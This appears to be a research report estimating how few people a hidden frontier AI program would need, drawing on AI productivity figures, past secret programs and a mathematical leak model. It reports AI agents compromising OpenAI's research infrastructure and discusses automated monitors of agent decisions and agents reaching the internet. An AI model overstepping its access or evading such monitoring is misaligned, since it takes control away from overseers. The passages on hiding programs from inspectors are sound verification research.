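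The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate researchers' productivity from the speed of progress. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR found, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which implies that it made researchers about 2.7 times as productive. That is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5, and it is based on benchmark scores instead of code. The same calculation with METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4 times, implies that researchers were about 1.7 times as productive. A reasonable central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 therefore seems to be that AI makes researchers two to three times as productive, with a real chance that the true figure is lower.

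### A hundred staff and half the work

Suppose a company has 100 people, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill half of everyone's time. People still have to check the results, which takes a fifth as long as doing the tasks did. What the company used to produce in a year now takes 50 person-years for the remaining tasks and 10 for checking, or 60 instead of 100.

| What the company does | People | Progress |
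|---|---|---|
| Wants the same output, and staff can cover for one another | 60 | unchanged |
| Wants the same output, but 20 people have skills nobody else has | 68 | unchanged |
| Keeps everyone and adds chips in proportion | 100 | 1.67 times |
| Keeps everyone and adds no chips | 100 | 1.32 times |

In the second row, the 20 specialists have to stay even though each has less to do, and only the other 80 people can be cut to 48. The last row uses Greenblatt's formula. Automating half the tasks removes half the jobs only if nobody needs to check anything and everyone is interchangeable.

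When AI can do some of the researchers' work, a project with a fixed goal needs fewer people. A company that would rather use AI to do more research keeps the same number or hires more. A laboratory racing its competitors would nearly always choose more research, but a government that only wanted to reproduce last year's model might not.

Whole projects are harder to hand over to AI than single tasks. If a project has ten steps and AI completes each one 83% of the time, it gets through all ten without help only 16% of the time. The best score is similar on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best model, Fable 5, at 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best model when the test first came out. These aren't AI research projects, but a research job also consists of many connected tasks.

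Suppose the 26% of tasks that AI leads at Anthropic would otherwise take 26% of staff time, and that checking the AI's work takes a fifth of that time, as before. Handing over those tasks would by itself let the company do the same work with about 79% of its staff. Most of the two- to threefold gain must therefore come from people working faster on tasks they still lead.

Dividing the older headcounts by this productivity gain gives a rough estimate of how many people the same work would take with AI. If each of the 137 people who helped build GPT-4 had been 2.5 times as productive, 55 could have done the work, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. The real number could be higher, because some specialists can't be spared and a secret program may not have AI agents as good as Anthropic's.

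Those agents are expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day, and 55 such researchers would need $96 million a year. A hidden program that bought that much from a commercial supplier would have one more outsider to worry about. If it ran a model on its own chips, it couldn't use those chips for training. Still, Scher points out that AI workers are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

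### Research staffs are still growing

The leading developers show no sign of shrinking. Anthropic's technical staff grew from roughly 1,000 in autumn 2025 to about 3,000 in September 2026, while the share of work that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter. OpenAI planned in March to nearly double its whole workforce by the end of the year. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish a count of its researchers, so the evidence on research staff comes mainly from Anthropic, whose figure also includes people who work on products.

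Junior staff make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical workforce than they used to, but the workforce has grown so much that their number has probably risen, from about 120 at the start of 2025 to about 420.

AI agents seem to be taking over the work of helping researchers fix broken experiments. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026 because agents are good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody lost a job, because the team moved on to improving other systems.

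This growth doesn't prove that the companies need 3,000 people to build a model, because they have the money to hire and each researcher is now worth more to them. But it does mean that nobody has yet shown publicly that a frontier laboratory can cut its research staff and remain at the frontier.

### The jobs that remain longest

People still decide what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the company says its staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that in about 400,000 coding sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

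AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took difficult points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Leadership may remain a human job the longest, because whoever pays for a secret program will want a person to answer for it, even if a model could plan the experiments. This takes few people, since Google named only 34 leads for the first Gemini model itself.

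AI barely reduces the number of people needed for physical work. A 10-megawatt data centre would still need 12 to 50 staff, however good its models were. If research automation goes far enough, a hidden program could have more people looking after its machines than doing research.

People have more checking to do as agents take on more of the work. In the 100-person company, raising the automated share from half to 90% would leave 10 person-years of ordinary work and 18 of checking, so most of the remaining staff would be checking the agents' work. Software can do much of this checking too. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers.

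A handful of people could read 50 transcripts a week, but they would also need the authority to stop the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A hidden program with too few overseers might miss such a break-in, and an agent that got onto the public internet could expose the program even if every employee kept silent.

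## Staff numbers and exposure in past secret programs

A hidden program should be easier to keep secret if AI lets it employ fewer people, but past programs provide only weak evidence for this. The United States hired almost half a million people to build the atomic bomb before the public heard of it, while Google failed to keep a search engine secret with about 300 people.

A foreign government can discover a secret program well before the public does, as happened with three of the four programs below. A newspaper that learns of a secret program will usually publish the story, but an intelligence service may tell nobody for years.

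### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* Far more people worked on it over time, because turnover was high. Each month, an average of 20% of construction workers left the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, and 17% left the uranium site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. At 17% a month, the average worker stays about six months. Wellerstein estimates that the project made about 485,000 hires by August 1945, nearly four for every job at the peak. The number of individuals may be somewhat lower, because the project could have hired some people twice.

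The historian Alexandra Levy says in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* that officials deliberately kept the project's purpose from most of its workforce, including many of the people who worked on the weapons. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that it was secret, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spotlight*. Many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

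Nobody seems to have counted the people who knew the project's aim. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Some of them didn't know the aim, and some scientists and officials elsewhere did, so a few thousand is a reasonable upper guess. The project could stay secret despite its enormous turnover because the turnover was concentrated among the other 98%. A builder who quit Hanford could describe a huge plant in the desert, but not what it produced.

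The government kept the bomb secret for three years and chose when to reveal it to the public. President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Six days later, the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the science, according to Atomic Archive.

Soviet intelligence learned of plans for a bomb from its agents in Britain in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. At least three people at Los Alamos then passed information to Moscow: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and a machinist, David Greenglass. Britain did not arrest Fuchs until 1950. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* says that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress, which had to pay for it. Keeping hundreds of thousands of workers ignorant protected the secret from American newspapers, but it did not stop spies among the people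 who had to know.

### Biopreparat

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It was already planning to expand its own program and hid much of the new work inside Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to develop medicines. Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the Ministry of Defence had perhaps another 15,000 in its own facilities.

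There is no good count of how many Biopreparat staff understood the program's purpose. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 to 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. They probably had the best chance of working out what their research was for, but the figure leaves out managers and army officers who certainly knew.

The Soviet government classified the program even more highly than its nuclear weapons because it was illegal under the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a special "F" clearance for people with access and says that even Biopreparat's managers weren't told about decisions at the top. Ken Alibek, an army colonel who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief, carried two identity documents, one identifying him as a civilian. He never told his driver what his meetings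 were about, but assumed the man had guessed some of it from overheard conversation.

These barriers were weaker than they looked. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), Alibek recalls learning more from colleagues on a smoking break than from a month of memos. Zilinskas also found that military scientists had told Biopreparat colleagues about weapons programs while working or relaxing with them. The gossip stayed inside the program, however. The security police gave scientists a reason to keep it there by telling them in briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found the briefings crude.

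Western governments missed at least one large clue to the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but a senior British official still called the threat from biological weapons nebulous. Governments had closed intelligence desks on the subject after the Biological Weapons Convention.

British and American intelligence learned the Soviet program's true size from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989 while visiting France. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, others to October. Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times as large as they had estimated. In 1992, Alibek left for the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the program had existed. The British public didn't learn Pasechnik's name until 1994. The program's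 true size therefore stayed hidden from rival governments for 18 years if counted from the secret order of 1971, or 15 if counted from Biopreparat's founding, and from the public for longer.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa built six nuclear weapons with a workforce smaller than that of many AI companies. *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (Buys, 2007) estimates that about 400 people were directly involved between 1970 and 1993. The workforce rose from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 230 in 1989. David Albright's history for the Institute for Science and International Security says it rose from 100 to 300, with about half doing weapons work by the end. Neither count includes the people who enriched the uranium.

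The government cleared only native-born citizens with no other nationality. In Buys's survey of former staff, the average stay was seven and a half years, which for 400 people comes to about 3,000 person-years. None of them appears to have told the public about the weapons before the government did.

A small team is easy to hide, even from other people who work on weapons. In 1972 and 1973, a few of the bomb's designers used a laboratory at an explosives establishment whose managers probably didn't know what the team was doing. The later weapons factory was a windowless building behind a sign that said "Workshop", deep inside a vehicle-testing ground.

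The rest of the program was much harder to hide. Uranium enrichment began secretly in a small warehouse in Pretoria, but so many organizations and individuals learned of it that the government announced it in 1970. The government said the uranium was for commercial use and did not mention weapons.

In August 1977, the Soviet Union detected South African preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States, which quickly confirmed them. That same month, an American official told the *Washington Post* that he was 99% certain the site was for an atomic test. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said that the Soviets had already raised the program with the United States in 1976. By 1983, American intelligence described a formal weapons program that had started ten years earlier, according to the James Martin Center for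 Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

President F. W. de Klerk admitted the program only in March 1993, after it had ended. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had arrived in 1991 and become suspicious when they saw a large stock of weapons-grade uranium. Details of their inspections then leaked to the press, and the African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, pushed the government to explain.

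South Africa's small staff seems to have kept the details secret for about two decades, but foreign governments still noticed a test site. Extra security sometimes drew attention. While dismantling the bombs, the weapons agency posted soldiers along a road to guard night-time shipments of uranium, then withdrew them when local people started asking questions.

The staff became a bigger risk after they lost their jobs. In March 1994, 16 former employees threatened to sell information to the highest bidder unless they received more than $1 million in severance pay. Their former employer went to court to stop them, and some of them later told Buys they had been bluffing.

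### Dragonfly

Google executives began discussing a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, in 2016, and engineers started work on it in early 2017. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* puts the staff at about 300, most of them full-time. Nearly all of them probably understood the app's purpose, since it removed banned websites from its results and returned nothing for some searches.

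Google tried hard to keep Dragonfly, its China project, secret. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that executives often avoided written notes and kept the project's teams from talking to one another, even about technical problems. They also warned some staff that they could be fired for discussing it. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said he learned of it from the press.

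The project stayed secret for a little over 18 months, until The Intercept (2018) revealed it on 1 August 2018, using confidential Google documents and an anonymous source who was not authorized to speak to journalists. The source objected to helping a government oppress its people and feared that other countries would copy the system. Chinese intelligence had little to discover, because Google had already shown the app to the Chinese government.

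Managers reacted by cutting off access to documents about the project, The Intercept (2018) reported two days later, but more information came out. By November, four people who had worked on Dragonfly, three of them still at Google, had spoken to the publication. The Intercept (2019) also obtained a mid-December message, marked "confidential – do not forward", in which an executive told the staff that they would move to new projects.

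Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who wrote a critical privacy report on Dragonfly, left for a startup in 2017. He said he would probably have resigned in protest if he hadn't received the startup's offer. He didn't speak about Dragonfly on the record until after others had exposed it. Staff who can easily find other work may therefore be less likely to protest while a project is secret, although they take what they know with them.

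### Staff numbers, time and penalties

| Program | Staff | People who understood the purpose | When a rival government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak; about 485,000 hires by August 1945 | probably a few thousand at most | bomb plans known before the project began | after 3 years, by announcement |
| Biopreparat | probably at least 50,000 | unknown | true size after 15–18 years, from a defector | after about 20 years |
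| South Africa | 230–300 at peak; about 400 in all | up to 400, plus officials | after about 6 years, from a test site and possibly a spy | suspected after 6 years, admitted after 22 |
| Dragonfly | about 300 | probably most of the 300 | Google showed China the app | after about 18 months, from a leak |

Total staff is a poor predictor of exposure in these cases. The two largest programs stayed hidden from the public for years, and the smallest stayed secret for the shortest time. Most people in the Manhattan Project had nothing important to reveal, so a count that includes them doesn't measure the risk.

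South Africa's program and Dragonfly had roughly similar numbers of knowing participants but very different results. Dragonfly's 300 people worked for at most about 450 person-years before someone told the press. At the same rate, South Africa's 3,000 person-years would have produced about seven leaks to the public, but there seem to have been none. One leak is far too few to establish a rate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that who the participants are, and what happens to them if they talk, can matter more than how many there are.

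One difference is the penalty for leaking. Google could fire a leaker, while a South African weapons designer or a Soviet scientist could go to prison or worse. Nobody in the three government programs is known to have exposed the secret to a newspaper while the program was still secret. But Fuchs and Pasechnik each told a foreign government despite the risk of severe punishment. Heavy penalties may therefore change whom people tell, since a newspaper can do little to protect a source from the secret police, whereas a foreign government can offer a new home. In a dictatorship, Scher's proposal of asylum for AI informants and their families thus looks more useful than a promise of anonymity.

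Staff also need a reason to want the secret kept. About two-thirds of the former South African staff who answered Buys's survey felt a sense of loss when the program ended and were proud of having worked on it. Only 14% thought the country should have kept its bombs. The survey reached just over a quarter of the staff, years later, so loyal employees may be overrepresented. Even so, their responses contrast with Dragonfly, where people inside the project began objecting in its first months.

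How long a program must stay secret matters partly because circumstances change. Biopreparat's two best-known defectors left as the Soviet Union was weakening or had just collapsed, and South Africa's unhappy staff made their threat after losing their jobs. A program that needs secrecy for only a year or two may finish before anything like that happens.

### Secrets that never came out

All four programs are known because somebody exposed or announced them, so they may understate how long secrets usually last. If governments ran ten secret programs, and four came out after five years while six stayed hidden for at least twenty, a historian would find only the first four and might conclude that secrets last about five years. The best-known mathematical model of leaks has the same problem because it relies on three exposed secrets: the PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study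 and misconduct at the FBI laboratory.

A smaller bias in the other direction is that well-known cases may include too many programs with unusually good security. A project that leaks in its first month may end before it has built anything, and few people will write its history.

The amount known about even the exposed programs varies, since the details often depend on a government's decision to release them. The United States published an account of the bomb within a week of using it, and South Africa let inspectors in after dismantling its weapons. Russia still keeps the Soviet documents on biological weapons classified. According to Zilinskas, none of the military officials who ran the Soviet program has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most available information comes from scientists and administrators on the civilian side. If the Soviet Union had survived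 and Pasechnik had missed his trip to France, this comparison might well have omitted Biopreparat.

These cases show that a large secret program doesn't always leak quickly. They can't show what proportion of secret programs stay secret, because nobody knows how many there have been.

### What carries over to AI

The controls at Los Alamos would be hard to impose on AI researchers in peacetime. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), staff lived in government housing, had their communications monitored and could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. Young scientists also needed draft deferments, as Wellerstein mentions, so leaving the laboratory could mean going to war. AI engineers today have better alternatives. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work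 at a startup. A government could offer them more money or forbid them to leave, but forbidding them is much easier for a dictatorship.

South Africa's rule on nationality would also be harder for some countries to follow than others. By some measures, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so an American program that accepted only native-born citizens would exclude many of the people it most wanted. DeepSeek's staff trained largely in China, which suggests that a Chinese program could follow the rule more easily. A Chinese program could also restrict its staff's travel, although the Soviet Union did this too and still let Pasechnik go to France.

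AI researchers change employers often, as several who worked on GPT-3 did, and they take valuable knowledge with them, unlike Hanford's builders. South Africa's weapons designers stayed for an average of seven and a half years, which limited the number of former staff who could talk.

The kinds of cover story that past secret programs used would work very well for an AI project. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at Biopreparat's sites, but it gave them a plausible reason to exist. South Africa hid its plans for a bomb behind commercial uranium work. An AI company would need less pretence, since it could train a secret model with the same staff and chips that it uses for its public ones, and an outsider who saw them all would have no particular reason to be suspicious. The company also wouldn't have to dig test shafts in a desert, though a new data centre could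 draw the same kind of attention if it appeared in satellite images.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to let a company develop its most advanced systems with fewer people than worked on Dragonfly, and to keep them secret from the public for months. It also expects the Chinese government to find out. The history of the Manhattan Project makes it plausible that a program could stay hidden from the public but not from a rival government, and South Africa's test site gives this some support. Biopreparat is the main reason for doubt, because it had tens of thousands of staff and Western intelligence services still underestimated it until one of its directors defected.

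## How many people in a hidden program would have to know

Like the Manhattan Project's workers, people on a hidden AI program would know different amounts about it, and they fall roughly into three groups.

Knowing participants understand both that the program is training a frontier model and that its organizers are concealing it. They include the researchers who design the model and the official who approves the money. Partly informed staff know that they are doing AI work but not that it is hidden or forbidden. This group may include a technician who replaces AI chips or an annotator who grades answers from an unnamed chatbot. Bystanders, such as electricians, delivery drivers and a publisher's clerk who licenses some text, see only a building, a shipment or a dataset.

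People can move between these groups without changing jobs. AI companies routinely keep unreleased models confidential, so an engineer on a hidden program might notice nothing odd. If a well-publicized treaty then banned large training runs, that engineer would know the run was illegal, unless they believed inspectors had approved it. A ban could therefore quickly turn many partly informed staff into knowing participants.

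### Estimates for three kinds of program

Nobody seems to have published such a count. The figures below are rough estimates for a single year, based on the sizes of real teams and data centres.

| Program | Knowing participants | Partly informed staff | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known model | 25–100 | 10–90 | 0–110 |
| Advancing the frontier with human researchers | 65–560 | 430–2,800 | 0–9,000 |
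| Advancing the frontier with heavy use of AI | 30–300 | 400–2,700 | 0–9,000 |

These sums give the numbers of knowing participants before rounding. "Leaders" means the managers, security officers and government officials who know about the program but don't build the model.

| Program | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known model | 10 for pre-training + 4 for post-training + 10 leaders = 24 | 67 authors of Olmo 3 + 30 leaders = 97 |
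| Advancing the frontier with human researchers | 53 core builders of GPT-4 + 10 leaders = 63 | 529 contributors to Llama 3 + 30 leaders = 559 |
| Advancing the frontier with heavy use of AI | 53 ÷ 3 + 10 leaders = 28 | 529 ÷ 2 + 30 leaders = 295 |

The allowance of 10 to 30 leaders is a guess, and it matters most for the smallest programs.

The low estimate for repeating a known model combines the top of Paino's range for retraining GPT-4 with the top of Lambert's range for applying a published post-training method. It assumes the team already has the code, data and experience. The high estimate is for a team that has to put all of this together itself, as the Olmo team did, although Olmo 3 was not a frontier model.

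The low estimate for advancing the frontier with human researchers assumes that only people in core roles know the secret, and that the other 84 people who helped build GPT-4 would have thought the project was ordinary. The high estimate assumes a team the size of Llama 3's in which everyone knows. Heavy use of AI would reduce the technical staff to between a third and a half of its size, since AI seems to make Anthropic's researchers two to three times as productive.

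Both ends of these ranges are somewhat extreme. A middle estimate for repeating a known model is 50 people, with 20 leaders and 30 builders, the number of people Arcee employs. A middle estimate for advancing the frontier with human researchers is about 160, with 20 leaders and 137 builders, the number who built GPT-4. If AI makes the builders 2.5 times as productive, the second total falls to about 75.

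Most of the partly informed staff work at the data centre or on the training data. A 10-megawatt site, big enough to reproduce an older model, needs 12 to 50 permanent staff. The high estimate for that case adds 40 annotators, the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT. A program at the frontier probably needs a site on the scale of Abilene, with 400 to 1,000 permanent staff. If humans do the research, the low estimate also includes the 30 or so annotators DeepSeek listed for V3. The high estimate includes the 1,500 annotators xAI once employed and the 307 people who worked on Llama 3 without being core contributors. Heavy use of AI changes these totals little, because it hardly reduces the work of looking after machines. It removes the annotators from the low estimate and half of the 307 from the high one.

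The number of bystanders depends almost entirely on construction. Abilene had up to 9,000 builders, and a new 10-megawatt site would need about 110 at the peak. A program that takes over an existing data centre needs no builders, which is why the low estimates are zero. Some suppliers and electricity workers would still see something, but there are no good figures for how many.

The high estimates in the same row shouldn't be added together, because the 307 people from the Llama 3 list are counted twice, once among those who know the program is hidden and once among those who don't.

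The frontier estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because they rely on team sizes from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic now has about 3,000 technical staff, who already use AI heavily. The high estimate of 300 holds only if building a new frontier model takes no more than about a tenth of them. The upper half of the range is therefore more plausible for a program meant to overtake today's leaders.

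The estimates also leave out turnover. If a fifth of the staff left and were replaced each year, about 220 people would know about the program after two years, rather than 160.

The row that matters to an inspector depends on what the rules forbid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run of more than a trillion trillion operations. Olmo 3 and Trinity Large both slightly exceeded that in pre-training alone. A country could therefore break this treaty with the kind of project that teams of 30 to 67 people have already carried out openly, and its model would still be far from the frontier.

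### What staff could tell inspectors

Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programs and interviews could expose violations, because large groups find it hard to collude without somebody letting something slip. They cite the contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini as evidence that AI development typically involves hundreds of people. The middle estimate of 160 for human researchers roughly fits this, but the estimates of 50 for repeating a known model and 75 for heavy use of AI fall below it.

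They recognize that a violator might involve only a few people, vetted and kept under surveillance, and that automation could reduce that number further. They therefore say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

However, their worry applies mostly to knowing participants. Partly informed staff have no secret to protect, so they could reveal a violation by answering an inspector's questions honestly. A technician might mention a hall full of chips the company never declared. Baker and colleagues also suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has told inspectors. An engineer who thought the project was routine could then notice that it was missing from the declaration. A large automated program might have only a few dozen knowing participants, but it would still have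 hundreds of people who could help inspectors in this way. A small program that repeated a known model might have only a dozen such people.

All this requires the country's cooperation. If a government refuses to let inspectors meet its staff, somebody has to come forward, probably an insider. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists contractors and local residents as potential whistleblowers, along with employees. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it examined worked for the organization they exposed. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, and a person who sees nothing wrong with the project can't have one. The thousands of builders at a new site therefore add much less risk of deliberate exposure than you might expect from their number, although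 they may still gossip.

The same 30 cases suggest that fear of punishment doesn't always keep people quiet. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and only 13% sought anonymity. The 13% figure may be too low, because whistleblowers are easier to study when their names are public. The cases also can't show how likely an insider is to speak up, because they leave out everyone who knew about wrongdoing and said nothing.

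Trying to hide the physical side of a program tends to add people. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to defeat monitoring devices in its chips would need staff to find weaknesses in them or tamper with them, any of whom could report the attempt. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a small team could in principle run a single secure facility, but that spreading a training run over hundreds or thousands of small sites would take a much larger team to install and operate them. The estimates above assume a single site, so they would be too low for a program spread over many.

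### Fewer researchers, or none

Scher instead asks how many people a government would have to watch. The usual answer is thousands or tens of thousands, counting only researchers relevant to frontier development. Including every software engineer and AI chip company employee would raise it to tens of millions. If there are 20,000 relevant researchers, a hidden program with 160 knowing participants would employ fewer than 1% of them, even if all 160 were researchers. An intelligence agency could keep track of 20,000 people, but to detect the program it would have to notice a very small change among them.

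Scher also thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons work, partly because it needs relatively few chips. Around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, according to an analysis Scher cites. A group doing only this early research with eight chips would need no construction crew and hardly any technicians, so its own members would be nearly the only people who could expose it. It would need far more chips to find out which ideas still worked in a large model, and would then start to depend on the people who run data centres.

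A ban would make recruitment harder. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends on whether researchers expect to be caught. If the number of willing researchers fell in proportion, 200 to 2,000 of the 20,000 would remain. That is more than any of the middle estimates requires, but these researchers would live in different countries, and many would never work for the same government.

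A secret project now needs both human experts and chips, but Scher expects it to need only chips once AI can do the research itself. The people who know about the project could then be little more than the 10 to 30 leaders, plus anyone they trusted to check what the AI was doing. AI can't yet do the research itself because it is still poor at inventing methods.

Some of the AI systems might themselves report a violation. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with a violation and to try to expose it. The organizers of a hidden program could have this training removed or left out, but the person who did that could talk.

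Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects secrecy to become easier well before AI can work without human help. His argument is about AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He predicts that, by default, only a few isolated teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest systems could do. He guesses that companies already announce new capabilities three to nine months after first having them.

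Kokotajlo describes two of the groups that would know, but doesn't estimate the total. A few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small number of company leaders and selected government officials would read their reports and make the decisions. Together, these groups could easily come to 50 people, not counting the researchers who build the systems. So the low estimate of 30 for heavy use of AI is probably too low for a program that takes safety seriously.

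Kokotajlo's comparison with Dragonfly, which had about 300 staff, fits the estimates better. Nearly the whole estimated range for a program that uses AI heavily is below 300, and it assumes only the productivity gains that AI seems to bring now. But Kokotajlo is describing a known company that conceals how good its latest system is. Such a company already has a data centre, a payroll and a public reason for both, so a government that started from nothing would need more people.

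Kokotajlo says the prediction could fail if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because its developers couldn't then keep it hidden. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to his group's scenario about an international AI agreement, says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### What dividing knowledge costs

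The low estimate for human researchers assumes that 84 of the 137 builders can do their jobs without knowing what the project really is. That would probably slow them down. In Interconnects, Lambert advises avoiding information silos because the people training the models find out what is possible, and the people who set priorities need that information. Without it, leaders may order a technical approach that the experiments don't support.

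Lambert thinks large organizations can keep teams apart when they don't have to design things together, as with a group that adapts a finished model for business customers. Separation would do more harm to the final decisions about a model's design and data, because those draw on results from all the other work. For a low estimate, it is therefore reasonable to assume that only the core builders are told, but they would have to share a great deal with each other.

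*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the delay with an invented company. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how another team's training method responds to different data. Without compartments, she asks a colleague on that team, who messages her the answer. Under the strictest arrangement the paper describes, she doesn't know who works on the other team. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write a summary that leaves out the method, and a security officer checks it before she receives it. The exchange now involves at least five people instead of two, and a follow-up question has to go through the whole process again.

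The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted didn't dispute that strict security measures have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it is particularly hard in AI research to confine each person to one compartment, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They don't estimate how much slower the work would be.

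Compartments of this kind prevent any single employee from giving away the whole method, but they reduce the number of people who know about the program only if some staff misunderstand what the project is. The researcher who chooses the data, for example, still knows that her employer is training a frontier model. If she also knows that the project is secret, she can expose it without understanding anyone else's work.

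If only the 53 core builders and 20 leaders know, the number of people keeping the secret falls from 157 to 73. Slower work would cancel out that benefit if the project took slightly more than twice as long, because the total time people spent keeping the secret would then be the same. A program that only wanted to repeat an old model might accept a long delay, but one trying to advance the frontier probably couldn't, because a model that arrives a year late may no longer be at the frontier.

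The best way to measure the slowdown would be an experiment in which researchers give several teams the same starting model, chips and target score, then randomly choose which teams share everything and which let members see only their own tasks. They would record how long each team took, how much computing it used and how often people repeated experiments that a colleague had already tried. For a project the size of Tülu 3, which took up to seven person-years, ten teams of each kind would need up to 140 person-years, or about $46 million in staff costs at the pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Smaller teams would be cheaper but would probably understate the slowdown, because they have less to coordinate. Teams of AI agents would be cheaper still, although agents may cope with missing information differently from people.

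Company records could also help. If a company restricted access for some teams earlier than for others, an outsider could compare the teams' progress, and how long staff waited for information, before and after the restrictions. The comparison would be imperfect because companies probably restrict their most important projects first and also give those projects the most chips and the best people. No frontier developer appears to have published such records.

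A study that measured the slowdown would also need to measure how well the restrictions worked. Researchers could ask staff afterwards what they had guessed about the project and when. The gossip at Biopreparat suggests that compartmentalization can slow an organization's work and still leave more participants who know the secret than it planned.

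## Mathematical models of leaks

A mathematical model of leaks can be used to estimate how likely one of about 160 people is to expose a hidden program before its AI model is finished. The best-known one comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show people who believe in vast scientific hoaxes how hard it would be to keep one secret. According to the model, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure in less than four years.

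The formula works for any number of people and any length of time, so it also applies to a secret AI program. But its result depends on the leak rate, which nobody has measured well.

### From one person's silence to the group's

Let p be the leak rate, so that each knowing participant stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If N people act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one leaks is

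φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then treats φ as the average number of exposures per year in a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that happen at random and independently of each other. In such a process, the chance that nothing happens for t years is exp(−φt). The chance of exposure is therefore

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

With GPT-4's 287 contributors and a leak rate of 0.000245 per person per year, the chance that everyone stays silent for a year is 0.932, so φ is 0.068. Over five years, that makes 0.34 expected exposures. Since exp(−0.34) is 0.71, the chance of exposure in that time is 29%.

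For small groups, φ is about pN, and the risk depends on N × t, the person-years of secret-keeping. Ten people who keep a secret for ten years run about the same risk as 100 people who keep it for one year.

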